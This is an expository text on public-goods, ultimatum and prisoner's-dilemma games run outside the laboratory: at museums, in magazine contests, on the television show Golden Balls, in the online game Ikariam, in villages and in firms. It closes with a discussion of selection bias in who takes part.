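At the Barcelona events, researchers persuaded visitors to play and explained the rules to them. People also face such choices without an experimenter present, when they want to pass the time in a museum, win a magazine's prize, appear on television or build up a town in an online game. These settings can offer far more players, or far more money, than a university could. But most were not designed to test a theory, so it is worth checking whether the payoffs form a social dilemma, whether people understood them, whether anyone could enter twice, and whether anything was randomized.

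### A fairness task in a waiting hall

The muZIEum in Nijmegen, a Dutch museum about visual impairment, has three touchscreen kiosks in the hall where visitors wait for their tours. They belong to the Donders Citylab, which Radboud University's Donders Institute and the museum opened in 2022 to involve the public in research. Sarah Vahed and Alan Sanfey used the kiosks for a study of fairness, published in *Communications Psychology* in 2025. Vahed describes the study in *What Bringing the Lab to the Public Taught Us About Fairness*.

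The task was an ultimatum game, like the one with lemonade at Burning Man. Visitors always played the person who accepts or rejects the offer. Each received four offers from anonymous partners, two generous and two selfish. Before answering each offer, they could open up to five boxes, each showing how that partner had treated someone else. The task took less than five minutes and paid nothing.

This is not a public-goods game, because it has no common pot and nobody can free-ride. Accepting an offer leaves both the responder and the pair with more money than rejecting it, so self-interest and the common interest do not conflict. The game is relevant to cooperation mainly because rejecting a selfish offer resembles paying to punish a free-rider.

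Visitors accepted more than 92 per cent of the generous offers and 34 per cent of the selfish ones. Vahed notes that these rates are close to those in paid laboratory studies. But museum visitors gave up no money by refusing a selfish offer, so the rates don't measure how much people would sacrifice for fairness. They do suggest that most visitors understood the task, since few people have a reason to turn down a generous offer.

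For each partner, between 79 and 89 per cent of visitors opened at least one box. Those who looked were much more likely to reject a selfish offer if the partner had been generous before. If the partner had always been selfish, looking made little difference. Vahed concludes that the information changed how people judged the same offer. The researchers controlled what the boxes contained, but visitors chose whether to open them, and those who did may have cared more about fairness or paid more attention. Opening the boxes automatically for a random half of the visitors would separate the effect of the information from the traits of people who seek it.

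The same caution applies to the finding that visitors opened more boxes in the afternoon than in the morning. People may become more curious during the day, or different people may visit at different times. Older visitors also accepted more offers, including unfair ones, but this comparison was not randomized either.

Radboud University's *Studying fairness 'in the wild' through the Donders Citylab* reports that more than 11,000 visitors did the task over 13 months. The museum has about 33,000 visitors a year, according to the university's *10.000 respondents in the CityLab at the muZIEum*, so nearly a third of them must have taken part. But the published results are based on about 18,672 decisions, or 4,668 people at four decisions each. The others presumably stopped early or were left out of the analysis, so 11,000 is better read as the reach of the kiosks than as the size of the sample.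 With no staff at the screens, a child could have played twice, or a family could have answered together.

### Contests by post

In June 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter announced a "luring lottery" in a column for *Scientific American*. The prize was one million dollars divided by the total number of entries. Anyone could enter by postcard until the end of the month, as many times as they liked. A person could make 100 entries by writing "100" on a single card, which made them 100 times as likely to win as someone who wrote "1".

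Suppose one person makes n entries and everyone else together makes M. The chance of winning is n / (n + M), and the prize is 1,000,000 / (n + M) dollars. Multiplying the two gives the average amount this person can expect to win:

expected winnings = 1,000,000 × n / (n + M)²

This amount rises until n equals M and then falls. A person who wants only money should therefore submit as many entries as everybody else combined. Three or more people can't all do this, so each has a reason to keep raising their number until the prize is worthless.

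Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reports that more than 2,000 postcards and letters arrived and lists how often some of the numbers appeared. The last column below shows what each number would have earned on average if exactly 1,132 other people had entered once each.

| Entries claimed on one card | Cards received | Expected winnings against 1,132 single entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,133 | $0.78 |
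| 10 | 49 | $7.67 |
| 100 | 61 | $65.88 |
| 1,000 | 46 | $220.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 33 | $1.00 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 11 | $0.001 |
| A googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) | 14 | Effectively nothing |

If only the 1,133 single entries had arrived, the prize would have been about $883. One card claiming a million entries brought it below a dollar, and cards claiming a googolplex reduced it to nothing. Some readers filled their cards with nines or exclamation marks (which stand for factorials). Others defined numbers so large that Hofstadter could not tell which was the largest, and the winner remained unknown.

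The largest numbers are poor evidence of selfishness, because sending them made no sense even for a selfish person. A free-rider in a public-goods game ends up with more money at the others' expense, but someone who writes a googolplex on a postcard destroys the prize for themselves as well. Many of these people told Hofstadter that they expected to "win", so they were probably competing to name the biggest number, or enjoying the joke. Hofstadter had expected such a response, which is why the lottery seemed a safe offer for the magazine to make.

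The count of entries excludes the readers who cooperated most, because they sent nothing. Hofstadter's solution relied on "superrationality", the idea that people who reason in the same way will reach the same answer, so each should choose whatever would be best if everyone chose it. Hofstadter guessed that 10,000 readers had studied the column carefully. If so, each should have rolled an imaginary die with 6,667 sides and sent a single entry only if one particular side came up. On average 1.5 entries would have arrived, and the expected prize would have been nearly $520,000, even allowing for a 22 per cent chance that nobody entered. By this standard, even most of the 1,133 people who made one entry were not cooperating. A few readers wrote to say that they had rolled the die and lost, but nobody knows how many others stayed out, either on principle or because they did not care.

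The same column describes a smaller game that does meet the strict definition of a social dilemma. Hofstadter wrote to 20 friends and asked each to choose once between cooperating and defecting, with the choice counting against all 19 others. Two cooperators earned $3 each from their pairing and two defectors $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 and the cooperator nothing. *Scientific American* provided the money. If k of the other 19 people cooperate, a player's earnings are:

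cooperate: 3k

defect: 5k + (19 − k) = 4k + 19

A player always earns k + 19 dollars more by defecting than by cooperating, where k is the number of other players who cooperate. Yet everyone earns $57 if all cooperate and only $19 if all defect. Of the 20 friends who played, 14 defected and received $43 each, and the six who cooperated received $15 each. The friends also explained their choices over the telephone, giving reasons that could not be inferred from the choices alone. One cooperator had tossed a coin, and another did not want to appear in print as a defector.

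In 1984, the American magazine *Science 84* invited its readers to ask for either a small or a large sum of money, which it would pay only if few people asked for the large one. Social Science Space (2015) describes a similar exercise that psychology lecturers use in class. Students choose either two or six points of extra credit, and nobody receives any if more than 10 per cent of the class choose six.

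In a class of 100, a student's best choice depends on how many others ask for six points:

- If fewer than ten do, asking for six earns four extra points and costs the others nothing.
- If exactly ten do, one more request leaves everyone with nothing, so asking for two is better.
- If more than ten do, the points are already lost and the choice makes no difference.

Asking for the larger amount is therefore not always better for the individual, as it would be in a strict social dilemma, and it is not always worse for the group. The class earns the most in total, 240 points, when exactly ten students ask for six, compared with 200 when everyone asks for two. A student who asks for six may be greedy, but may also think that one more such request will stay within the limit, or that the points are already lost.

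With thousands of magazine readers, one person's request is very unlikely to change the outcome, so there is almost no selfish reason to ask for the small sum. The remaining motive is mostly a sense of what one ought to do. A teacher can also make sure that each student answers only once, whereas a magazine would struggle to tell how many cards came from one household.

### Splitting or stealing on television

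Each episode of the British television show *Golden Balls* (2007 to 2009) ended with a choice over much larger sums. The last two contestants each secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared it equally. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. In *Split or Steal?*, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) analysed the choices of 574 finalists in 287 of the 288 episodes. The average jackpot was £13,416, the median was £4,300, and the largest was £100,150. The finalists took home about £2.8 million, more than most researchers could spend on a single experiment.

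Finalists chose to split 52.8 per cent of the time. The rate was about 45 per cent for all but the smaller jackpots. A finalist playing for £4,300 against an opponent who splits 45 per cent of the time would win £1,935 on average by stealing and half that by splitting. Splitting therefore cost nearly £1,000, far more than anyone could lose at the Barcelona events.

The game is only a "weak" prisoner's dilemma. Stealing doubles a contestant's money if the opponent splits, but if the opponent steals, the contestant leaves with nothing either way. A contestant who expects the opponent to steal can therefore split without losing any money and look good in front of a national audience. When only one contestant steals, the pair's total winnings stay the same, whereas a free-rider in a public-goods game reduces the group's total. The pair lost the money only when both stole, which happened in a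 quarter of the episodes.

The size of the jackpot on *Golden Balls* was largely a matter of chance. Balls with hidden cash values came out of a lottery machine, and the contestants voted two of the four players off the show, trying to keep the valuable balls in the game. A random draw from the remaining balls then set the jackpot. On other shows that economists have studied, contestants built up the prize by answering trivia questions, so the people who played for the most money also tended to know more. Differences in how contestants behaved with large and small jackpots are therefore easier to attribute to the money itself on *Golden Balls*.

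Finalists split 73 per cent of the time when the jackpot was £500 or less. The rate fell as jackpots grew, then levelled off at about 45 per cent. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler call this "big peanuts": £500 is a lot of money in most experiments but seems trivial on a show where people hope for tens of thousands. They found support for this in the early episodes, when few contestants had been able to watch the show and learn what a normal jackpot was. For the same actual jackpot, doubling the largest amount that could have come up raised cooperation by more than 12 percentage points.

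It is more surprising that contestants did not cooperate conditionally, since conditional cooperation is one of the best-supported findings from the laboratory. The two finalists talked briefly before choosing, and about half promised to split. Those who promised were about 31 percentage points more likely to do so, which made a promise the best single predictor of a person's choice. Yet their opponents were no more likely to split in return. Both finalists split in 31 per cent of episodes, only slightly more than the 28 per cent expected if their choices were unrelated. The payoffs may be part of the reason, because a contestant who expects the opponent not to split loses no money by splitting. Contestants were, however, about 21 percentage points less likely to split with someone who had earlier voted to remove them from the show, though only 28 finalists were in this position.

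The contestants almost certainly understood the rules, because they had applied to be on the show and the producers had auditioned them for their skill at the game. The producers also wanted "a good mix of characters", so the finalists were not a random sample of the British public. Sixteen episodes featured people who had already been on the show, but van den Assem and colleagues report that leaving them out hardly changed the results.

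Unlike a student laboratory, the show allows a comparison between students and other people. After accounting for traits such as age and education, the students among the finalists were no more or less likely to split than anyone else. There were only about 50 of them, so a difference of 15 percentage points could easily have gone undetected. Age mattered a good deal for men. At 20, they were 22 percentage points less likely to split than women of the same age, but the gap was smaller among older contestants, and from 46 onwards men were significantly more likely to split. The show ran for less than three years, so the data cannot separate the effect of growing older from a difference between generations.

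### Wood for the island's sawmill

A video game can attract far more people than a television show, and they can play for months. *Sea Hero Quest*, a phone game built to study navigation, had more than four million players. *From Players to Participants* (Salouhou, Dubourg and colleagues, 2026) estimates that testing them one at a time in a laboratory would have taken a full-time researcher 500 years. But a custom-built game often costs between 50,000 and 300,000 euros. None of the ten projects listed in the review is about cooperation. Unlike a navigation test, which one person can take alone, a public-goods game needs a group that stays together, and commercial multiplayer games already have such groups.

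Otten, Frey and colleagues (2022), in *Human cooperation in changing groups in a large-scale public goods game*, used records from the online game *Ikariam*. Players run towns on ancient Greek islands, with up to 17 players per island. They need wood to develop their towns and get most of it from a sawmill that everyone on the island shares. The more wood the islanders have contributed to the sawmill in total, the faster each of them can extract it, including those who have contributed nothing. The data cover about 135,000 players, 11,300 islands and 1.5 million decisions over 28 two-week periods.

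The game's designers had built the public good into it for entertainment, and the researchers did not assign the players or set the rules. The researchers had a very large set of observations on how cooperation changes when people keep joining and leaving a group, which is hard to study in laboratories. Earlier experiments on this had only 100 to 300 participants.

The sawmill is a public good because nobody can be excluded and one player's use doesn't slow down anyone else's. But contributing may not always be a sacrifice. In the standard game, a token in the pot pays out once and returns less to the contributor than they gave, whereas an improvement to the sawmill keeps producing wood. If a contribution of 100 units gave every islander one extra unit a day, a contributor who left after a month would lose 70 units, while one who stayed for a year would gain 265. A purely selfish player might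 therefore contribute if they expected to stay long enough and could not get more from spending the wood on their own town.

In some ways the islanders behaved like players in a laboratory. On islands without newcomers, they first contributed 40 to 60 per cent of their available resources and gave less over time, and smaller groups gave a larger share. But the decline was slow. After accounting for newcomers and group size, contributions fell by about 0.27 percentage points every two weeks, or about 7 points over the year.

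The arrival of newcomers was associated with a much larger drop, of about 2.7 percentage points in the group's average contribution for each additional newcomer in a period. Players gave 14 per cent on average in the period when they joined an island and 32 per cent once they were established there. After ten periods, or 20 weeks, they gave about 40 per cent. Since one player can have towns on up to 12 islands, Otten and colleagues could compare the same person as a newcomer on one island and an established member on another. The difference therefore isn't simply due to less generous people moving around more.

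A rough calculation suggests that the newcomers' own low contributions explain most of the drop. The data imply an average of about 7.5 players per island. If one of them gives 14 per cent instead of 32, the average falls by 18 / 7.5, or 2.4 percentage points, close to the observed 2.7. That leaves only about 0.3 points that could come from established players cutting their contributions in response to a new arrival.

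It is less clear why newcomers give less. Otten and colleagues discuss one possible explanation, that newcomers have no shared history with the group and have yet to learn its norms. But a newcomer has also just founded a town and may need the wood for its first buildings. Comparing the same player across islands doesn't remove this difference, because players usually have more developed towns on the islands where they are established. Most players have had weeks of practice with the rules, but an experienced player has just as much reason to build up a new town first.

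The game lets players have towns on several islands, so it is not a problem that the same player appears in several groups. It would be a problem if one person had several accounts, because the 135,000 "players" are presumably accounts, and someone with two would count as two people. This probably has little effect on the averages, but it could matter on a small island where one person controls two of the four towns and so receives twice the benefit from every contribution.

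The company that runs such a game could test the explanations by giving a random half of the newcomers enough free wood for their first buildings and seeing whether they then contributed as much to the sawmill as everyone else. If they still contributed less, a lack of shared history or norms would be a more convincing explanation.

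## Games in villages and workplaces

Newcomers to an island in *Ikariam* had no shared past with the other players, but people in a village or a firm come to the game after years of favours and quarrels. They will also see one another again the next day. These ties can affect their choices. If others find out that a player kept the money, a neighbour may later refuse that player a loan, or a colleague may stop helping. People may also give because they like the others, feel they owe them something or expect them to give too, even if nobody will find out.

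Keeping choices secret can largely remove players' fear of consequences, but not their affection for each other or what they expect of each other. Researchers usually do not want to remove these, because the ties between villagers or colleagues are often what they are studying.

### Two paths in Honduras

For *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, Marios Papamichalis, Nicholas Christakis and Feng Fu invited 40 randomly chosen adults in each of 134 villages in the hills of western Honduras to play a public-goods game between June 2022 and June 2023. They had a map of who was friends with whom in these villages. Just under half of those invited played, 2,591 people in total.

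The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups of five and seated them so that they could not talk. Players made their choices on tablets and saw their groupmates only as avatars. The researchers doubled contributions, so each lempira contributed returned 0.4 to the giver. A player who kept all 12 lempiras in a round earned 7.2 more than by contributing them, about a seventh of a day's income in the region. Players did not know in advance that there would be ten rounds.

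The average contribution fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, a decline like the one among students. Individual players changed much less than this suggests. In the first round, 1,527 people gave at least 6 lempiras, and 69 per cent of them were still doing so in the last round. Of the 1,064 who began below 6 lempiras, 82 per cent also ended there. In a statistical model that sorts players into two states, the average contribution is about 9 lempiras in the high state and 4 in the low one. There were few moves between the states, and more of them were down than up.

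Papamichalis and colleagues conclude that cooperation splits early into two lasting paths. The paths clearly persist, but players are less sharply divided than this implies. When the researchers grouped players by their full ten-round histories, two groups fitted better than three or more, with a score of 0.36 on a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups. The "high" group of 1,826 players included 276 who began and ended the game contributing less than 6 lempiras.

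They also report a "tipping point" at 5.75 lempiras. Players who gave less than this tended to give more in the next round, and those who gave more tended to give less. Contributions therefore tended to move towards this amount, whereas they would move away from a tipping point. This would be expected if each person varied around their own usual level, because an unusually high contribution is then likely to be followed by a lower one.

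The mathematical model in the paper produces two paths in a different way. It begins with the altruism term described earlier, d × c^α. With α at one half and a net cost of 0.6 for each lempira given, a player's best contribution is:

c* = (0.5 × d / 0.6)²

A d of about 2.9 gives the observed 5.75. So far the model has only one level of giving. To produce two levels, the researchers assume that players dislike giving the same amount as their groupmates gave in the last round. If this dislike is strong enough, players near the common level do better by moving away from it, some up and some down. This assumption is odd because most research on these games finds that people like to match what others do.

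### The 60 per cent threshold and the role of friends

A village had an even chance of finishing with high contributions when about 60 per cent of its players (uncertainty range 55 to 64 per cent) started by contributing more than 5.75 lempiras. High final contributions were usual above that share and rare below it. Papamichalis and colleagues call this share a critical mass and suggest that a programme could try to reach it by encouraging well-connected villagers to give early.

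That is a lot to infer from the figure. Across all the villages, 59 per cent of players began with at least 6 lempiras, so the "critical" village is almost exactly average. If villages that start above the average tend to stay there, a threshold near the average can appear without any tipping. The players in a village also played in three or four separate groups and saw only their own group's results, so generous players in one group could not have encouraged those in another. The village figure does not mean that three generous players out of five will sustain cooperation in a group.

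The evidence on friends is also weak. Each additional friend was associated with contributing an extra 0.03 lempiras per round. Players named seven friends on average, so a person with 14 friends would give about 0.2 lempiras more than the average player, or 3 per cent of the typical contribution. Men gave 0.57 lempiras more than women, which equals the difference associated with 19 additional friends. Neither the number of enemies a person had nor whether their household had enough food made a clear difference.

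These are correlations, and sociable people may differ from others in many ways. Few of them can have been giving to their friends, because a player with seven friends in a village network of about 194 people could expect only 0.15 friends among four randomly chosen groupmates. The true figure would be higher if friends came to the session together. The experiment also did not test whether well-connected people can lead others, because a popular villager's avatar looked like anyone else's.

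### What the random groups reveal

Players were assigned to groups at random, so researchers can compare people who had different kinds of groupmates. Papamichalis and colleagues used groupmates' gender, religion and ethnicity to predict how much those groupmates gave, and found that this predicted giving had almost no effect on a player's own contribution in the same round.

They regard this as natural, since nobody saw the others' choices until the round was over. But the groups stayed together, so by round eight a player with generous groupmates had already had seven rounds with them and plenty of time to respond. An effect near zero therefore suggests that groupmates had little influence, unless the estimate is too imprecise to tell. It may well be, because replacing one woman with a man among a player's four groupmates changes their average contribution by only about 0.14 lempiras.

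Their main estimate is very different. If groupmates gave one lempira more in the previous round, a player gave about one lempira more in this one. The researchers used groupmates' contributions from two rounds back to predict their contributions in the previous round, then related these predictions to the player's choice. This method, known as instrumental variables, works here only if contributions from two rounds back affect the player's choice only through contributions in the previous round. But players had seen the results of both rounds and could remember them, so the earlier round could also affect their choices directly. Groupmates' earlier giving was also partly a response to the player's own. Random grouping does not solve either problem, because it determines who is in a group and not how much they give.

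A simpler model of the same choices showed almost no link between a player's contribution and what their groupmates gave in the previous round. Because one method puts the influence near zero and another puts it near one, its strength is still an open question. The experiment gives much firmer evidence that most people in these villages who started as high or low contributors remained so.

### Fishing in crews and fishing alone

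Researchers also use the game to compare communities that live in different ways. Gneezy, Leibbrandt and List (2014), in *Ode to the sea*, studied two groups of fishermen about 50 kilometres apart in Brazil. One group fishes at sea, where heavy nets, waves and currents force the men to work in crews of two to eight. The other fishes on a lake, where the men work alone because the boats are small and the equipment is light. Crew members can leave the hard pulling to others, and the researchers expected crews to develop norms against this.

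The men played a single round of a public-goods game in groups of three. Each man had ten points, worth one Brazilian real each, and every point contributed paid half a point to each member of his group. The sea fishermen contributed more than the other fishermen. They also trusted their partners more in a trust game and gave more to an orphanage outside their own community, a difference in giving that is hard to explain by concern for their crewmates. Both sets of fishermen took similar risks in an investment game and earned about the same from fishing.

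Nobody assigned these men to the sea or the lake, so something other than teamwork may have caused the difference. Gneezy and colleagues tested two other explanations. One was that cooperative men might have chosen the sea, but the researchers met no fisherman who had moved from one setting to the other, and the results held when they left out men who had moved into or out of fishing villages. The other was that the seaside communities might be more cooperative in general, but women who did not fish behaved alike in both places.

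These checks help but leave gaps. A man who could not get along with any crew might have left the village and so never played the game. The comparison with women is evidence against a cause that affects everyone, but not against one that affects only the men, such as the danger of the sea. The 102 sea fishermen came from only three sites, so one unusually friendly village could account for much of the result.

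The timing and order of the games also differed. The lake fishermen played the public-goods game in the spring of 2008 and the trust game months later. The sea fishermen played all their games in one session that autumn, starting with the trust game. If thinking about trust makes people more generous afterwards, some of the gap comes from the order of the games. Using the same order at both places would have removed this doubt, but no change in procedure could have removed the others.

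### Games after a sanitation campaign in Mali

A game can also help measure the effect of a programme. Researchers choose at random which villages receive the programme, later run the same game in all the villages, and compare contributions between those that received it and those that did not. But villagers may connect the game with the programme and play as they think its organisers would like.

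Alzua, Cardenas and Djebbari (2025), in *Effective community mobilization*, ran public-goods games in 121 villages in Mali. The villages belonged to a randomized trial of a campaign that brought people together to discuss open defecation and persuade one another to build latrines. The campaign had greatly improved sanitation. The researchers ran the games in 2013, after the trial's final survey, and took care not to mention latrines. They called the game *foroba*, the local term for a common pot, and paid people in goods such as batteries, pens and lighters.

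An average of 18.5 people played in each village, all in one group. Each player had a single token. Keeping it earned the player 10 points, while giving it earned everyone in the group 1 point, including the giver. In a group of average size, each player would therefore earn 18.5 points if everyone gave and 10 if everyone kept. In the smallest group, which had 11 people, full cooperation would have earned each player only 1 point more than no cooperation. Keeping the token always earned a player 9 points more than giving it, but the gain from full cooperation increased with the number of players.

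In the first round, before any discussion, 72 per cent gave their token. This is high for a game in which a player who gives loses nine of the ten points. The name may have raised the share, since villagers know *foroba* as something people usually contribute to. Before each of the next two rounds, the players talked for five minutes. One discussion was open. In the other, the researchers told a randomly chosen player that the group earned the most if everyone gave, and that player then led the talk. The share who gave was 8.3 percentage points higher in these two rounds than in the first.

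The main result compares rounds with and without discussion, so it measures the effect of talking, which was one part of the campaign. It does not compare villages with and without the campaign, so it does not show that the campaign made anyone more cooperative. Papamichalis and colleagues give an example from Sierra Leone of a game used in a wider evaluation, where researchers studying reconciliation after the civil war measured contributions to local public goods in 200 villages.

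Alzua and colleagues think that 8.3 points understates the effect of talking, because contributions usually fall over successive rounds. But these players heard no results until all three rounds were over, so they could not have been discouraged by seeing others hold back. Having a few villages play three silent rounds would have shown whether contributions fell without talking.

The comparison between led and open discussions is more reliable because their order was random. When the led discussion came first, it raised giving by 8.6 points, and the open discussion that followed added almost nothing. When the open discussion came first, it raised giving by 5.6 points, and the led discussion then added another 4.3. Having someone say plainly what would be best for the group seems to have helped.

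Whether the leader had given their own token in the silent round did not seem to matter. Villages whose leader had given were already 15 points ahead before anyone spoke, and were 9 points ahead after the led discussion. The leader's own choice accounts for about 5 points of the initial gap, since the leader was one person in a group of 18.5.

### Colleagues in two French factories

In a large firm, unlike in a village, researchers can form groups of people who share an employer but do not work together. Charness and Villeval (2009), in *Cooperation and Competition in Intergenerational Experiments in the Field and the Laboratory*, asked whether older employees are worse team players, as some employers fear. Of the ten companies they approached near Lyon, a maker of dialysis products and a truck manufacturer agreed to take part. The players were 48 employees under 30 and 39 over 50.

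The personnel departments kept supervisors out of their staff's sessions and separated members of the same work group. Employees played two series of eight rounds in groups of three, with new groups for the second series. Each player had 20 units per round, and each unit put in the pot returned half a unit to every group member. In one series, the players knew whether their groupmates were young or old. Charness and Villeval repeated the game in their laboratory with students and retirees, who are also included in the table.

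| Players | Average contribution, all 16 rounds | Known to be in a group of their own age | Known to be in a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger employees | 6.41 | 6.35 | 6.93 |
| Older employees | 7.46 | 7.43 | 8.26 |
| Students | 4.13 | 4.69 | 4.33 |
| Retirees | 7.31 | 8.01 | 7.01 |

The older employees gave about one unit more than the younger ones, so there is no sign that they cooperate less. The gap between students and young employees is more than twice as large, although the average ages of these two groups were less than five years apart. Charness and Villeval suggest that people learn the benefits of cooperation at work. They may be right, but engineering and business students also differ from young factory staff in education and in the jobs they want.

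In the firms, young and old both gave more in mixed-age groups, while in the laboratory both gave less. Assignment to mixed groups was random, so this comparison is fairer than the one between young and old. But the 87 employees formed only 29 groups at a time. Differences of less than one unit between a dozen or so groups could easily change in another pair of firms, so they are a weak basis for advising companies to mix their teams.

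### Pay and thanks at a software company

Deversi, Kocher and Schwieren (2020), in *Cooperation in a Company*, could compare employees' choices in the game with their pay. They invited 2,799 people at a large software company to an online experiment, and 910 took part during working hours in 2017 or 2019. Each employee was randomly placed in a group of three and divided 10 euros between themselves and a shared pot. Every euro in the pot paid each member 50 cents, as in the French firms. They played one round and learned no results beforehand.

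The software employees contributed 79 per cent of their money on average, compared with 32 and 37 per cent for the younger and older French employees. These figures are not directly comparable, because the French averages cover 16 rounds, in which people saw what their groups gave and contributions declined, whereas the software employees chose only once.

Some participants may also have wanted to look cooperative in a study at their own workplace. To check this, Deversi and colleagues added a version in 2019 in which each euro in the pot returned only 0.30 euros to each of the three members, so the group lost money on every contribution. The average contribution fell from 7.89 euros to 3.71. Most people evidently noticed the change, but 3.71 euros is still a lot to contribute when the group loses money, so some may have been confused or wanted to make a good impression.

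The researchers also used the laboratory test for conditional cooperation, in which people state how much they would give in response to what the others give. They called the 345 people who gave more than the others on average "net-givers" and the 201 who gave less "net-takers". The remaining 364 matched the others. Net-givers had received annual pay rises about 1.5 percentage points smaller than those of net-takers. Net-givers also received about 50% more of the thank-you awards that colleagues can send one another through the company's intranet, and sent more than twice as many.

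Deversi and colleagues suggest that recognition makes up for the money that cooperative employees miss out on. But the difference in pay rises was 4.4 points among people whose bonuses depended on their own results, who were mostly in sales and consulting, and close to zero among those whose bonuses depended on the company's results. Fewer than 200 participants were on individual bonuses, and the net-takers among them may simply have sold more. Wage levels, as opposed to rises, showed no link with cooperation.

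Thank-you awards are also rare, and only about 11 per cent of the employees had sent one. The link between sending them and behaviour in the game is interesting mainly because it connects the game with something people do at work. Other researchers have tried to make similar connections with Ethiopian forest users and Brazilian fishermen. The link is far from showing that thanks keep people cooperating when money does not.

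### What anonymity means among people who know one another

In all these studies the players chose in private, but what they could keep private varied. A villager in Honduras did not know which four of the 20 or so people in the room were in the group. Any neighbour in the room had about a one-in-five chance of being one of them. Although the players could not punish or thank anybody during the game, they could still think of the group as "us".

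Secrecy is harder to maintain after the session because groupmates' earnings differ only by what each of them kept. If one Honduran villager gave 40 lempiras over the ten rounds and a groupmate gave 90, the first went home with 50 lempiras more. Two neighbours who remembered their group's results could work out that they had played together, and then which of them had given less.

In Mali, each player dropped a slip of paper into the pot whether or not they were giving, so onlookers could not tell who gave, and the researchers paid people privately. But neighbours could compare their batteries and lighters on the way home and work out how much each had given. This was easier because everyone in the room belonged to the same group and each token kept was worth exactly ten points more to a player than a token given. A player who foresaw the comparison had a selfish reason to give. People who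 have played can also talk to those who play later, a problem researchers have studied in Rwanda.

Some players may worry more about the researchers than about their neighbours. In Brazil, the experimenters turned their backs while each fisherman moved his points between two coded envelopes, so they did not see what he gave either. This protects his privacy well, but nobody can correct him if he mixes up the envelopes.

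In workplace games, the main concern is that the employer might learn what each employee chose. The French personnel departments knew who had taken part because they had invited them, but the researchers promised not to pass on anyone's choices. The software company did not receive individual results either, but the researchers there had to link each person's choices to their pay records. They therefore used codes instead of names and could not have used unmarked envelopes. Employees had to trust this arrangement, and some of the two thirds who did not take part may have declined because they did not trust it.

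## Who takes part and who is missing

Two thirds of the employees invited to play at the software company stayed away, as did just over half of the villagers invited in Honduras. The share is usually larger at a festival stall, and often nobody counts it. If the people who stay away cooperate less than those who play, the game overestimates how cooperative the public is.

Recruiting a wider variety of players does not remove this problem. A sample is diverse if it contains many kinds of people, and representative if it contains them in the same proportions as the population being studied. The Barcelona festival games had players aged 10 to 87, but few visitors over 65 were willing to play. Suppose a quarter of a town's residents are over 65 but only 5 of 100 players are. Researchers can weight these five players' results to count for a quarter of the average, but the five would then represent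 all the town's older residents, including those who would not want to play a game at a festival. A representative sample can also be quite uniform. For example, 40 people drawn at random from a fishing village may nearly all fish.

### A small difference in willingness

Suppose 1,000 people visit a fair, and half of them are cooperators, meaning here that they would contribute if they played. Of the 500 cooperators, 6 per cent stop at the stall, which makes 30 players. Of the other 500, only 4 per cent stop, which makes 20. So 30 of the 50 players, or 60 per cent, are cooperators, ten percentage points more than among the visitors. This is selection bias, and the staff at the stall would hardly notice the difference in willingness that caused it. In general terms, if p is the share of cooperators among all visitors, a the share of cooperators who stop and b the share of the others who stop:

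share of cooperators among players = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

A larger crowd does not correct the error. With 50 players, chance alone could move the result by about 14 points in either direction. With 100,000 visitors and 5,000 players, that margin shrinks to 1.4 points, but the result still centres on the wrong figure, 60 per cent, and the researchers would be more confident in it.

A high participation rate limits the bias from self-selection. If 900 of the 1,000 visitors played, at most 56 per cent of the players could be cooperators, even if every cooperator at the fair took part. With only 50 players, researchers who know nothing about the other 950 visitors can conclude only that between 3 and 98 per cent of all visitors are cooperators. It is therefore worth counting the people who refused or walked past.

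Weighting the players by age and gender corrects the bias only if cooperators and non-cooperators of the same age and gender are equally likely to take part. They may not be, because helpful people may be more willing to do a researcher a favour, while a cash prize may attract people who care more about money.

### When a randomised comparison still holds

Many experiments compare two versions of a game instead of measuring how much people give. Suppose researchers tell a randomly chosen half of the players that an earlier group gave generously. Cooperators who hear this give 4 tokens more, and the others do not change. Random selection tends to put the same share of cooperators in both halves, so the difference in average giving is a sound estimate of the effect on these players. If 60% of the players are cooperators, the difference is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 tokens on average. Among all visitors,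 of whom 50% are cooperators, the effect would be 0.5 × 4 = 2 tokens.

If everybody gave 4 tokens more on hearing the news, selection would make no difference. But when the people who take part respond differently from those who don't, the result fails to carry over, and even its direction can be wrong. For example, if cooperators give 4 tokens more but non-cooperators give 5 fewer because they feel their money is no longer needed, the average contribution rises by 0.4 tokens among the players but falls by 0.5 among all visitors.

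*Who cooperates?* (2017) reports a public-goods experiment with representative samples, in which the researchers varied what people expected others to give. Higher expectations raised contributions. Almost half of the population were conditional cooperators, who were on average richer, younger and more educated than the rest. A message that raises these expectations would therefore probably have a larger effect on a festival crowd of young graduates than on the country as a whole.

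A comparison among the players themselves can also be biased if one version of the game makes people quit. If half the players are randomly assigned a message that takes three minutes to read and the impatient ones leave, those who remain no longer resemble the other half, so random assignment no longer makes the two groups comparable.

### Students and other volunteers

Of more than 1,500 cooperation studies since 1958, 85 per cent used unrepresentative groups of students and 80 per cent used Western samples, according to a review cited in *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025). Gneezy and Imas point out that students are much alike in age, education, income and cognitive ability, so studies of them reveal little about how cooperation varies with these traits.

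The direction of the bias in laboratory samples depends on the comparison group. Gneezy and Imas report that participants from rich Western societies tend to be more generous in fairness games than people elsewhere. But within France, the students in Charness and Villeval's laboratory gave little more than half as much as the retirees.

Selection also takes place inside the university, because only some students volunteer. In *Self-selection into laboratory experiments*, Abeler and Nosenzo (2015) sent first-year students different recruitment emails, which mentioned the money they could earn, the importance of helping research, or both. Sign-ups dropped by two thirds when the email left out the money. They conclude that students come mainly to earn money, so laboratory volunteers are unlikely to be unusually generous.

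A stronger design measures people before they decide whether to volunteer. In *Selection into Experiments* (2019), researchers first tested the social preferences, patience, risk-taking and cognitive skills of two cohorts of first-year students in class, and separately invited them to the laboratory with different emails. Mentioning money raised participation by 50 per cent, whereas it tripled sign-ups in Abeler and Nosenzo's experiment. In *Do lab experiments misrepresent social preferences?*, Falk, Meier and Zehnder measured students' prosocial inclinations using a donation made outside any experiment. Students with stronger prosocial inclinations were not more likely to take part in experiments.

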